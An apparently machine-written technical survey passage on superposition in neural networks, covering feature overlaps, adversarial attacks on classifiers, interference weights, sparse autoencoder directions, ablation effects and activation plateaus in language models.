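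Compound words suit superposition well because two of them rarely end at the same token. Interference would therefore mostly consist of false alarms, in which the readout for "social security" rises on another phrase whose direction overlaps with it.

But a probe would also improve with more neurons if the layer had a rotated orthogonal code. The argument for superposition depends on possible phrases far outnumbering neurons, but a layer need not represent every possible phrase. It could also represent "social security" through separate features for the previous word and the current one, which would make the code compositional. A more direct test of interference would compare each readout's false alarms with the overlaps between phrase directions.

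The paper also presents evidence from the weights. In toy models, neurons that take part in superposition tend to have large input weights and negative biases. The same pattern in Pythia suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. This evidence is weaker, because a negative bias might be useful for any neuron that should be inactive on most inputs, even one not involved in superposition.

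### Token directions in language model heads

Researchers can read a large set of directions directly from the weights of a language model's final matrix, called the head. The head has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a token by taking the inner product of its row with the last activation vector. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treated these rows as feature directions in four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

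After scaling each row to length one, they found that the average squared overlap between rows roughly followed 1/m. They describe the data as quite noisy and did not fit a line to them. They conclude that the models are in strong superposition because every token's row had a length well above zero and the vocabulary is much larger than the width.

The result is weak evidence for superposition because random rows would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The spread of the overlaps would be more informative. In toy models trained by Liu and colleagues, the overlaps between the most strongly represented features usually varied less than those between random directions, so training had spaced the features more evenly than chance. The same comparison on real heads would at least distinguish a learned arrangement from a random one.

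The head's rows are also readout directions, vᵢ. A layer can have any number of these because a decoder can read any weighted sum of the stored features. A head with 50,000 rows computes 50,000 scores from an activation vector of a few thousand numbers, but this does not show that the vector holds 50,000 features that vary separately.

Liu and colleagues also report an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, which describes the model's loss, not the overlaps. Their toy model predicts that interference adds an amount to the loss proportional to 1/m. They fitted the losses of the four families on four datasets with the formula

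loss = C/m^α + a constant,

where all the models share C and α, and each combination of family and dataset has its own constant. The best value of α was 0.91, close to the predicted 1, although the gap is about twice the stated uncertainty. Wider models also tend to be deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth contributes to the loss in a way they did not measure. Shi and colleagues consider the link between the toy model and these fits empirical, with its mechanism still to be established.

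### Adversarial attacks that follow the overlaps

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. If classes share dimensions, an attacker can exploit the interference between them, so successful attacks should reflect the overlaps between class directions. These attacks reveal errors made by the network itself rather than by a separate decoder.

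Suppose the five features of the pentagon, numbered in order around the circle, each carry the evidence for one class, and the network chooses the class with the highest readout. The most efficient attack for moving the decision from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to wᵢ·(w₂ − w₁). This is −0.69 for class 1, +0.69 for class 2, +1.12 for class 3, 0 for class 4 and −1.12 for class 5. Most of the change is therefore in the evidence for classes 3 and 5, which are not part of the intended switch. If the directions were orthogonal, the attack would change only the evidence for classes 1 and 2.

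*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small linear networks. Each input gave some amount of evidence for every class, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. The network passed this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

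The attacks closely matched the predicted changes, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of zero. However, the predicted change in a linear network is the gradient that the attack follows, so a close match was likely whatever the directions were.

The controls are more convincing. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. Changing the network's answer required changing the evidence for the two classes involved, which also changed the correct answer. In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay orthogonal to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the cross-talk formula predicts.

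They also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the final classification step. For each successful attack, they measured how much the change to the image raised or lowered each class's score, and correlated these shifts with those predicted from the class directions. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have made the correlation high automatically.

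| Dataset | Correlation, one dimension per five classes | Correlation, one dimension per class | Average overlap, one dimension per five classes | Average overlap, one dimension per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The overlaps in the table are average absolute cosine similarities between class directions. The correlation fell on every dataset as the layer widened, which fits the superposition account.

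Part of the fall would probably occur anyway, because a narrow layer has few directions in which an attack can shift the activation vector. A shift in a random direction that favored the target class over the original one would have an average cosine similarity with the predicted direction of about 0.64 in 2 dimensions and 0.26 in 10. These figures are only a rough guide because the experiment compares patterns of class scores instead of the directions themselves, but a similar effect should apply.

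CIFAR-100 is harder to explain this way. With 100 dimensions for 100 classes, its correlation was still 0.34, compared with about 0.08 for a random shift. There were enough dimensions for every class, but the class directions still overlapped enough to shape the attacks. Stevinson and colleagues note that the overlaps reflect similarity between classes, such as "cat" and "dog".

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) provides some related evidence. Toy models trained on attacked inputs represented fewer features, and the features they dropped had higher average interference. But in the clearest experiment, Elimadi had made the dropped features 30 times weaker than the rest, which might be enough to explain why the models dropped them.

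### Interference weights

Overlap also affects the connections between features in different layers. If a network should connect feature A only to feature B, but C's direction overlaps with B's, A will also have some connection to C. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these unwanted connections interference weights. They describe the work as an informal note and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

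Their simplest toy model compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tried to recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so any connection between different features is interference. They compared two ways of identifying it:

- Removing a connection and measuring the loss. The loss rises if the connection was useful and stays the same or falls if it was interference.
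- Training a second model from a different random starting point. The useful connections in the two models agreed, while the interference weights did not.

The size of a connection was less reliable. In a more complicated toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful connections and interference weights overlapped in size. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for interpretability research, reports the same problem in a trained transformer, where both helpful and harmful connections occurred at all sizes. The note also presents what it describes as the first known demonstration of an interference weight in a trained transformer based on the weight's effect on training loss.

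The comparison between models gives a different result for the vision transformers. Stevinson and colleagues compared networks trained from different starting points and found that the networks' patterns of overlap had a correlation of 0.80 or higher in every configuration. If the networks had packed unrelated classes together arbitrarily, different pairs should have overlapped each time, so the data must have largely determined which classes shared directions.

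### Related features that share directions

Features can overlap even when a layer has enough dimensions to separate them. The simplest example is a pair of features that always have the same value. A layer with two dimensions could give each feature its own direction, or it could use one direction for both, with w₁ and w₂ identical and each of length 1/√2. With the shared direction, reading the first feature returns ½f₁ + ½f₂, which equals f₁ because the two values are the same. Half of the readout is cross-talk, but it causes no error. Sharing also reduces the total squared length of the two vectors from 2 to 1, so a training method that penalizes large weights would favor it.

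Prieto and colleagues extended this argument to larger sets of features. If the features are correlated strongly enough that m directions capture all their variation, a linear network can recover them perfectly even though the features' own directions overlap. The squared lengths of the feature directions then sum to only m. If the network instead keeps every feature at length one and filters out the interference with a ReLU, the sum is about d, the number of features.

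They demonstrated the two solutions with 12 features correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than 6 dimensions, a ReLU network arranged the features in a circle that followed the correlations, so that related features helped reconstruct one another. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own orthogonal direction. In this experiment, features overlapped only when there were too few dimensions, and correlation determined which ones overlapped.

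A penalty on large weights can make a network behave as if it were short of dimensions, even without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 384 dimensions for 10 classes. As they increased the penalty, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6, leaving most of the dimensions almost unused. Over the same range, the correlation between the adversarial attacks and the pattern predicted from the overlaps between features rose from 0.14 to 0.79. If only the classes count as features, the network had fewer features than dimensions, so this is not the strong case of superposition.

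Correlation brings feature directions together only in some cases. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features sometimes merge, while features that rarely occur together tend to take opposite directions. In the synthetic experiments of Stevinson and colleagues, inputs that were always active in pairs took orthogonal directions, which prevented interference between them. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model with two groups of features that never appeared together and found that overlaps between the groups varied more than overlaps within them, with some large negative values. Shi and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the training objective as well as on the correlation, so there is no single formula for subtracting the effect of correlation.

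Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, call interference incidental if a network saves space by using the same dimensions for unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, which seldom appear together. They call it structural if the shared dimensions represent a relationship between the features, such as the order of the days of the week. Incidental interference is different from incidental polysemanticity, which arises by chance in a layer with enough room for all the features.

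Ivanov and colleagues' main example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. They find such groups with the frame operator, an m × m matrix built from the feature directions that does not depend on the order of the features. Its eigenvalues are 1.5 in the plane and 2 along the line. Their reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, are the dimensionalities of the features in each group.

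This recovers the groups but does not show why they formed. Toy models also learn a triangle with a dimensionality of 2/3 for unrelated features that have to share a plane. The total squared overlap does not help either, because at 3.5 in this example it is close to the minimum of 3.33 for any five directions in three dimensions. To distinguish incidental from structural interference, a researcher needs to know how the features behave in the data or what the network uses their relationship for.

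### Controlling for correlation

One control is to compare only pairs of features that occur together at similar rates. These pairs should also be unrelated in meaning, because features can be closely related even if they rarely occur together, such as the days of the week, when a sentence usually mentions only one. If unrelated, uncorrelated features still overlap in a way that predicts errors, correlation is a less likely explanation. Individual overlaps will be small, typically around 0.02 in a layer with 3,072 neurons, so the test has to combine many pairs.

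A researcher can also write inputs that break the usual correlation, such as a passage about Christmas in July. Cross-talk that normally helps should then cause errors. Networks can make mistakes on unusual inputs for other reasons, so the comparison should include equally unusual combinations of features whose directions hardly overlap. This test can show that the cross-talk is real but not why the directions overlap, because incidental and structural interference would both cause errors.

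Performance on ordinary inputs can help show whether two features overlap only to save space or because the network uses one to help reconstruct the other. If a researcher could cancel the cross-talk between them without changing anything else, performance should stay the same or improve in the first case and get worse in the second. Measurements of interference weights use this principle, but testing every pair takes a lot of computation, since a million features have about 500 billion pairs.

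Retraining a network from different starting points shows whether the data determine which pairs of features overlap, but not whether the layer had enough dimensions, because the same overlaps can recur even when dimensions are severely limited. Stevinson and colleagues gave seven classes a strong cyclic correlation and found nearly identical arrangements across small networks that had only two dimensions for those classes. Attacks designed for one of these networks worked on another 98% of the time, compared with 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated.

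None of these controls establishes the strong case without a feature count, because even unrelated features could overlap by chance in a wide layer.

### Overlaps between sparse autoencoder directions

In most hidden layers, researchers cannot read the feature directions from the weights, so they often use the directions of SAE latents instead. Errors in the SAE then affect the measured overlaps. If the SAE splits one feature into several latents with similar directions, the measurements include large overlaps that do not exist between the network's features. If the SAE misses features, the measurements omit their overlaps, and the remaining features seem less densely packed than they are.

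The results can be misleading for the earlier layer of 1,000 orthogonal features with positive and negative values, for which an SAE needs 2,000 latents. Each latent would have an overlap of −1 with its opposite partner and a dimensionality of 1/2. The total squared overlap would be 2,000, exactly the minimum for 2,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. The geometry would be identical to that of 2,000 features packed into opposite pairs, although the layer has no superposition. As with two features in one dimension, distinguishing the two cases requires examining the inputs that activate each pair.

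## Reading the geometry of ablation and perturbation effects

Overlaps between feature directions show how a layer stores features, but not whether later layers use those features. Researchers can test this with ablation, in which they remove part of an activation vector and record what changes. If features overlap, removing one should also damage others, so the pattern of damage is evidence about the geometry.

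### Removing a neuron

Ablating a single polysemantic neuron gives little information about that geometry. In the two-feature code rotated by 45 degrees, setting the horizontal neuron to zero leaves only (f₁ + f₂)/√2 on the vertical one. Both readouts then equal (f₁ + f₂)/2, so each readout loses half of its own feature's value and gains half of the other's. In the pentagon, when each feature is active alone, setting the vertical neuron to zero leaves readouts of 1, 0.095, 0.655, 0.655 and 0.095 times the five features' values.

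Ablating the neuron damages several features in both codes, although only the pentagon has superposition. The damage depends on where the neuron's axis lies relative to the feature directions. As with the word-sense neurons in GPT-2, ablation can show that some neurons matter for certain inputs, but not how the layer stores the features.

### Removing a feature direction

A more informative test removes an estimated feature direction and measures the effect on every other feature. If wⱼ has length one, projecting it out replaces the activation vector h with

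h′ = h − (wⱼ·h)wⱼ.

Suppose only feature i is active, and wᵢ and wⱼ both have length one. Projecting out wⱼ scales feature i's readout from fᵢ to [1 − (wᵢ·wⱼ)²]fᵢ. Repeating this for every pair of features gives a matrix. Each entry is the fraction of its readout that one feature keeps when the other's direction is removed. An orthogonal code has zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else, however the code is rotated, while the pentagon gives a different matrix.

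| Feature read | Remove w₁ | Remove w₂ | Remove w₃ | Remove w₄ | Remove w₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.905 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| 3 | 0.345 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.905 | 0.345 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.905 | 0 | 0.905 |
| 5 | 0.905 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.905 | 0 |

The damage is even greater than these numbers show. Without w₁, the plane collapses to a line on which features 2 and 3 point in the same direction, with lengths of 0.951 and 0.588. An activation of 0.588 could then mean that feature 3 has the value 1 or that feature 2 has the value 0.62, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

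Errors in the estimated directions can make an orthogonal code look as if its features overlap. If the estimate of w₁ has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true direction, removing it removes only 0.81 of feature 1's value, and the losses in the other features can add up to 0.19. Adding up the losses in each column helps distinguish this error from real overlap, because in an orthogonal code the total cannot exceed 1 for any direction of length one, even if the estimate is wrong. In the pentagon the total is 2.5 for every such direction in the plane. A total above 1 does not establish the strong case, since the pair of directions 60 degrees apart gives 1.25. An SAE that splits one feature into several similar latents would also inflate the total.

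In a wide layer, most effects of removing a single feature direction would be too small to measure. Random directions in 768 dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/768, so removing one would reduce each of the others by about 0.13%. Removing many at once makes it easier to tell random directions from orthogonal ones. If a researcher projects out 100 feature directions, the remaining features lose about 100/768, or 13%, of their value if the directions are random, and nothing if they are orthogonal.

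The results also depend on how the researcher removes a feature. Projecting out w₁ deletes everything along that direction, including the part that comes from other features. Switching off an SAE latent subtracts only that latent's estimated contribution, ideally f₁w₁. Suppose features 1 and 3 of the pentagon both have the value 1, so interference reduces the readout of feature 3 to 0.19. Projecting out w₁ changes this readout to 0.345, while subtracting f₁w₁ restores it to 1. Under superposition, removing one feature can therefore improve the readout of another. A matrix of effects is hard to interpret unless the researcher states which operation produced it and which features were active.

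### Nonlinear codes and downstream compensation

In a nonlinear code, the effect of a perturbation depends on the starting activation. For example, the earlier neuron signals a cat with an activation near 1 and a car with an activation near 2, so subtracting 1 changes a car signal to a cat signal but erases a cat signal. A researcher can look for this dependence by applying the same change to many inputs.

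A linear readout from the same layer can't show whether the effect of subtracting a fixed vector depends on the starting activation, because the subtraction always changes the readout by the same amount. The researcher has to use a nonlinear decoder or the network's output. But later layers are nonlinear, so the effect on the output can vary with the starting activation even if the code is linear. Such variation therefore suggests a nonlinear code but doesn't prove there is one.

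Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. Suppose that removing feature 1 would lower the score of the correct answer by 1, but another component becomes more active when the feature is missing and adds back 0.7. The measured effect is only 0.3, so the feature seems less important than it is. If that component also changes other features, the matrix will contain effects not caused by overlap.

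Layer normalization can produce similar effects without any learned backup. Suppose two orthogonal features both have the value 1, so the activation vector has length √2. Removing one reduces the length to 1. If the next step rescales every vector to the same length, the remaining feature ends up 41% stronger than it would have been without the ablation.

Measuring the readouts before any later layer acts avoids these problems, but doesn't show what the network uses. A researcher can separate the direct effect on the output from compensation by repeating the ablation with later components held at their original values. The difference between the two matrices shows how much those components responded.

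### Activation plateaus and stable regions

An ablation tests only one size of change per input. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) varied the size by rotating activation vectors near the start of GPT-2 Small's residual stream toward random vectors, without changing the activations' length. They measured the change in the model's predictions using KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another.

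For real activations, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by about 68% of its length. Heimersheim and Mendel call this flat region an activation plateau. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately.

The same pattern appears between pairs of real activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually replaced one prompt's activation after the first layer with another's. For two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in "very" or "in", the model's final activation stayed close to its original value, jumped partway through, and then stayed close to the value for the other prompt. For similar prompts, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud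 of "dust", the change was closer to linear. They concluded that the space contains stable regions, within which the output varies little, and that similar prompts often share one.

Janiak and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps between plateaus became sharper with model size and with training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. Training must therefore create the plateaus, but this alone doesn't show that superposition causes them. They reported similar results for several other families, but not for Gemma.

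In *Activation Plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the plateaus to particular parts of GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter as more layers separated the perturbation from the measurement. Holding the outputs of the attention layers fixed had little effect, but holding the MLP outputs fixed eliminated the plateaus. A version of the model without layer normalization produced almost identical curves. MLPs therefore seem to be necessary for the plateaus, but this would be true under many explanations, since MLPs contain most of the model's elementwise nonlinearity.

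### The case for interference suppression

Heimersheim and Mendel proposed that plateaus occur because the network suppresses interference. A network that computes with overlapping features has to stop small errors from accumulating across layers, and it could do this with thresholds that suppress small readouts. A random perturbation adds a little to many readouts, much as interference does, so it would have little effect until it became large. A perturbation along one feature's direction would cross a threshold at a much smaller size.

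Suppose a layer with 768 dimensions has 20,000 features in random directions, and an inactive feature affects the output only if its readout exceeds 1. A random perturbation of length r changes a typical readout by r/√768. The largest of the 20,000 increases is about four times that, so the first feature crosses its threshold when r is about 7, whereas a perturbation along a feature's own direction only needs a length of 1.

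But a rotated orthogonal code would produce almost the same result. With 768 orthogonal features and the same thresholds, the largest increase is about 3.2 times the typical one, so a random perturbation needs a length of about 9 to cross a threshold. There would still be a plateau, and feature directions would still be more sensitive than random ones. The explanation depends on thresholds, which a network could use to suppress any kind of noise.

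A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post similarly objected that a model that performs well should give similar outputs for similar inputs, which produces plateaus around real activations. If the model also reads information along particular directions, it will be more sensitive to those directions than to random ones. Heimersheim agreed that the results could not distinguish superposition from its absence, but replied that good performance does not explain how the model suppresses the change.

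There is also some evidence that independent thresholds for each feature don't fully explain plateaus. If they did, any sparse sum of real features should lie on a plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found no plateaus around artificial activations built from SAE latents, even when they matched statistical and geometric properties of the latents. The latents may be poor estimates of the features, or plateaus may depend on which features normally occur together. The second explanation would fit the view that networks are robust mainly around the kinds of activation they produced during training.

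### Sensitive directions and the starting activation

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that moving one real activation toward another changed the predictions sooner than moving it toward a random vector. They used the difference between two real activations as a rough substitute for a feature direction, since it should involve far fewer features than a random direction.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) identified a flaw in the comparison. Moving from x toward y adds a multiple of y − x, which also subtracts part of x, so the perturbation partly ablates the original activation. At the halfway point, every feature active in x has lost half its value, unless y also contains it.

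Lee and Heimersheim replaced the direction with y − z, the difference between two activations unrelated to x. They tested this with real activations and with random vectors that matched the mean and covariance of real ones. Perturbations that included −x had a larger effect than those that did not. Without −x, real and random vectors gave nearly the same results. Heimersheim later added a note to the original post, saying that the baseline problem might largely explain the sensitive-directions result.

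Removing an active feature and strengthening it by the same amount can have very different effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Lindsey compared setting an SAE latent to zero, which subtracts its contribution fᵢwᵢ, with doubling it, which adds fᵢwᵢ, in a four-layer transformer. According to Lee and Heimersheim, ablation had a much greater effect. If so, sensitivity along a direction depends on the sign of the change and on whether the feature is active, so one number per direction can't describe it.

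### The dispute over SAE errors

An SAE never reconstructs an activation vector perfectly, so inserting the reconstruction into a model perturbs the model. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) found that this perturbation, applied to GPT-2 Small's residual stream, changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as a random perturbation of equal length, measured by KL divergence. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token. Correcting the reconstruction's length did not close the gap either, so the cause was the reconstruction's direction.

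One commenter read this as tentative evidence for both interference suppression and SAEs. If the latents' directions are right but their values are slightly wrong, the error would lie along a few feature directions and cross their thresholds, while a random perturbation would spread over many features and stay below them. Gurnee replied that this explanation would predict a large effect for almost every reconstruction. In the tests, some reconstructions did far more damage than random perturbations, but many did about the same amount.

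Gurnee listed a simpler explanation first, that the random baseline was unsuitable. Suppose activations use only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the rest do not affect the model's output. Half of a random perturbation's squared length then has no effect, while an SAE's error lies mostly in the dimensions that matter. If KL divergence grows with the square of the effective length, the SAE error will appear twice as damaging from this alone. By the same reasoning, ratios of 2.2 and 4.5 would require the model to use about 45% and 22% of the dimensions. These estimates are rough because, with plateaus, the effect does not always grow with the square of the length.

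Lee and Heimersheim repeated the analysis with differences between two real activations and between two random vectors with matching covariance. Both baselines were generally much closer to the SAE errors. The gap nearly disappeared at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write that the effect disappears in this follow-up work, which is a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim make.

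The result removes the main reason for thinking that SAE errors need a special explanation, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. A difference between two real activations contains changes to many features, so matching its effect is a low standard for a reconstruction.

Each baseline answers a different question, as the table shows.

| Direction of the perturbation | What it matches | Why an SAE error or latent might still differ |
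|---|---|---|
| Random, equally likely in every direction | Length | It may lie in dimensions the model uses more |
| From the starting activation toward another one | Length, and the typical location of activations | It may not subtract the starting activation |
| Difference between two covariance-matched random vectors | Length, and the variances and correlations of activations | It may resemble real activations in other ways |
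| Difference between two unrelated real activations | Length, and the structure of real differences | It may affect fewer features, or more important ones |

The last two baselines are the best controls for a claim about feature directions. With the improved baseline, Lee and Heimersheim found that some SAE latents had larger effects than the control and others had smaller ones. Latents from SAEs with fewer active latents per input had larger effects. Lee and Heimersheim were surprised that latents from SAEs that Braun and others had trained to preserve the model's output were no more influential than latents from ordinary SAEs.

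Matching length may not be enough, because changing an activation's direction can have a different effect from changing its length. In Pythia models, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that rotating activations raised the language modeling loss up to 42.9 times as much as changing their length by a comparable amount. The pattern differed in other architectures.

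### Comparing single directions with mixtures

A newer test avoids part of the baseline problem by comparing feature directions with mixtures of the same directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, first found how far they had to rotate an activation toward each of two directions to leave its plateau. They then rotated it toward combinations of the two. Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts of each direction in the combination, as fractions of the amounts needed when each is used alone. They fitted the points where the combinations left the plateau to the curve

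x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, an equal mixture leaves the plateau at the same distance as either direction alone. If p is above 2, the equal mixture has to go farther, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). In the limit of large p, each direction has an independent threshold, and the factor is √2, or about 1.41.

They expected p to be above 2 for feature directions if the network suppresses interference, and about 2 for other directions. Their main candidates were contrastive directions. Each is the average difference in activations between prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They also tested SAE latents and MELBO directions, which an algorithm finds by maximizing the change in a later layer. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B.

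| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% confidence interval | Extra distance for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
| Average of random activation differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

The control in the fourth row is especially useful because it is built the same way as the contrastive directions, but from randomly paired prompts, so the difference between them probably comes from the concepts. The contrastive result also held in five other models and with different layers, thresholds and measures of the response. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The effect is small, though, and the interval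 for MELBO directions barely excludes 2.

A high p also doesn't imply high sensitivity, because the fit scales each direction by its own threshold. The earlier post *Finding features in transformers* (2026) reports that contrastive directions produced a much stronger response than SAE latents, which needed much larger perturbations. SAE latents can still have p above 2 if mixtures of them need even larger perturbations than single latents do.

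Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim connect the result to superposition through a limit on what p = 2 allows. If p is 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares along at most m orthogonal directions, so it cannot favor more than m feature directions over all their mixtures. A network with strong superposition would need p above 2 to favor more than m.

A value of p above 2 doesn't establish superposition, because a rotated orthogonal code with a separate threshold for each feature would also produce one. The 33 contrastive directions in the experiment could easily belong to such a code. In the toy model that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used as a check, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them, so the values in language models could be underestimates. But every version of the toy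 model had at least four times as many features as neurons. Running it with at least as many neurons as features would show whether p responds to superposition or only to thresholds.

They also mention two alternatives to interference suppression. Plateaus could reflect general robustness that the network learned, or a mechanism that returns perturbed activations to a curved surface where real activations lie. A preliminary search for directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. A value above 2 may therefore be necessary for a feature direction but does not seem to be sufficient.

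### Evidence that a network uses a direction

Interventions can support claims that probes cannot. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, from claims that a feature is present in a layer to claims that explain the network's computation. They place a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring how the network's behavior changes.

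A probe can read many combinations of features that a network never uses, so counting features by probing alone can give too high a number. If later layers use a combination such as "French and formal", removing its direction should affect formal French text more than other French text or other formal text. The researcher also has to check that the damage is not just the sum of the effects of slightly weakening the separate "French" and "formal" directions, since the combination's direction may overlap with both.

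A large effect from ablating or perturbing a direction shows that the network depends on something along it, but the direction could still mix several features. A small effect could mean that the network doesn't use the feature, that later layers compensate, or that the perturbation stayed within a region where the output barely changes. Even a complete matrix of effects with many off-diagonal entries well below 1 would be evidence that features overlap, but not that the network has too few dimensions to represent them separately.

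## Detecting nonlinear and compositional codes

A failed test for superposition rarely shows which rival explanation is correct. Nonlinear and compositional codes lead to their own predictions, and researchers have tested some of these by editing a network's activations and observing how it behaves.

### The gap between linear and nonlinear probes

One test for a nonlinear encoding is to train two probes for the same property, one linear and one with a hidden layer. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the network may encode the property nonlinearly, or it may store the property as a sparse feature in superposition. In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues, two rare features share one dimension with opposite signs. Each has a fixed direction, but a ReLU decoder recovers them much better than any linear decoder can.

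The table compares this opposite pair with two other simple cases. One is the earlier neuron, whose activation is 1 for a cat, 2 for a car and 0 otherwise. Cats and cars never appear together, and the probe must detect cats. The other is a layer with two independent features on orthogonal directions, where the probe must detect inputs with exactly one of the features. Each feature is present in 5% of inputs for the opposite pair and the cat/car neuron, and in 50% for the orthogonal features.

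| What the layer stores | R², best linear decoder | R², linear map and one ReLU | R², two ReLUs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair in one dimension | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cat as 1 and car as 2 on one neuron | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Two orthogonal features, probed for "exactly one" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In all three cases, the best nonlinear decoder does much better than the linear one, but only the cat-and-car neuron uses a nonlinear encoding. With the orthogonal features, the nonlinear decoder computes the combination itself.

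The kind of nonlinearity a decoder needs is more informative than the size of the gap. One threshold is enough for the opposite pair, but detecting cats requires a response that rises and then falls along a single direction. This comparison is only suggestive in a wide layer, because features in superposition can also need a complex decoder when many are active at once.

A linear probe can also predict a value almost perfectly when the model encodes it nonlinearly. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters on the current line of text. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, although the model's representation of the count lay along a twisting curve. A half circle would give a linear probe an R² of 0.986 if the values were spread evenly around it, because position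 along the diameter rises steadily with the value.

### Scaling an activation vector

If features are linear, the length of an activation vector should affect how strong the features are, but not which ones are present. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* tests this in InceptionV1 by multiplying a hidden layer's activations by a constant. This changed the predicted class even though the direction of the activation vector stayed the same. Scaling up the activations for a picture of a cougar, for example, made the network classify it as a cheetah.

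As with ablation, nonlinear later layers could produce this effect even if the layer's own code were linear. Suppose two orthogonal features have values 2 and 1. The score for one class equals the first feature, and the score for another is three times the amount by which the second feature exceeds 0.5, so the scores are 2 and 1.5. Doubling the activation vector changes them to 4 and 4.5, which flips the prediction even though each feature still has its own direction.

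Another objection is that scaling produces activations unlike any the network normally encounters. The paper accepts this objection and tries to identify where a direction loses its usual meaning. In a ReLU network, the activation vectors that switch on the same set of later neurons form a region called a polytope. Within one polytope, the rest of the network acts as a linear map plus a constant, so the researchers expected the predicted class to change where a scaled vector crossed many polytope boundaries.

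The results only partly supported this. The boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation vector and zero, but the predicted class also changed often at large scales, where boundaries were sparse. The dense band appeared in trained networks even when the starting vector was random noise, and did not appear in untrained networks.

The evidence better supported another prediction, that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. In the trained network, this difference was small but significant. Superposition could also explain it, since thresholds that suppress interference create boundaries too. The paper also reports that directions found by a standard factorization method mostly kept a single meaning across polytopes in both InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small. Sensitivity to scale can therefore coexist with linear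 features.

A stricter test would vary one feature's magnitude within its normal range and check whether the feature's meaning changes, as it would if a magnitude of 1 meant "cat" and 2 meant "car".

### Onion codes in recurrent networks

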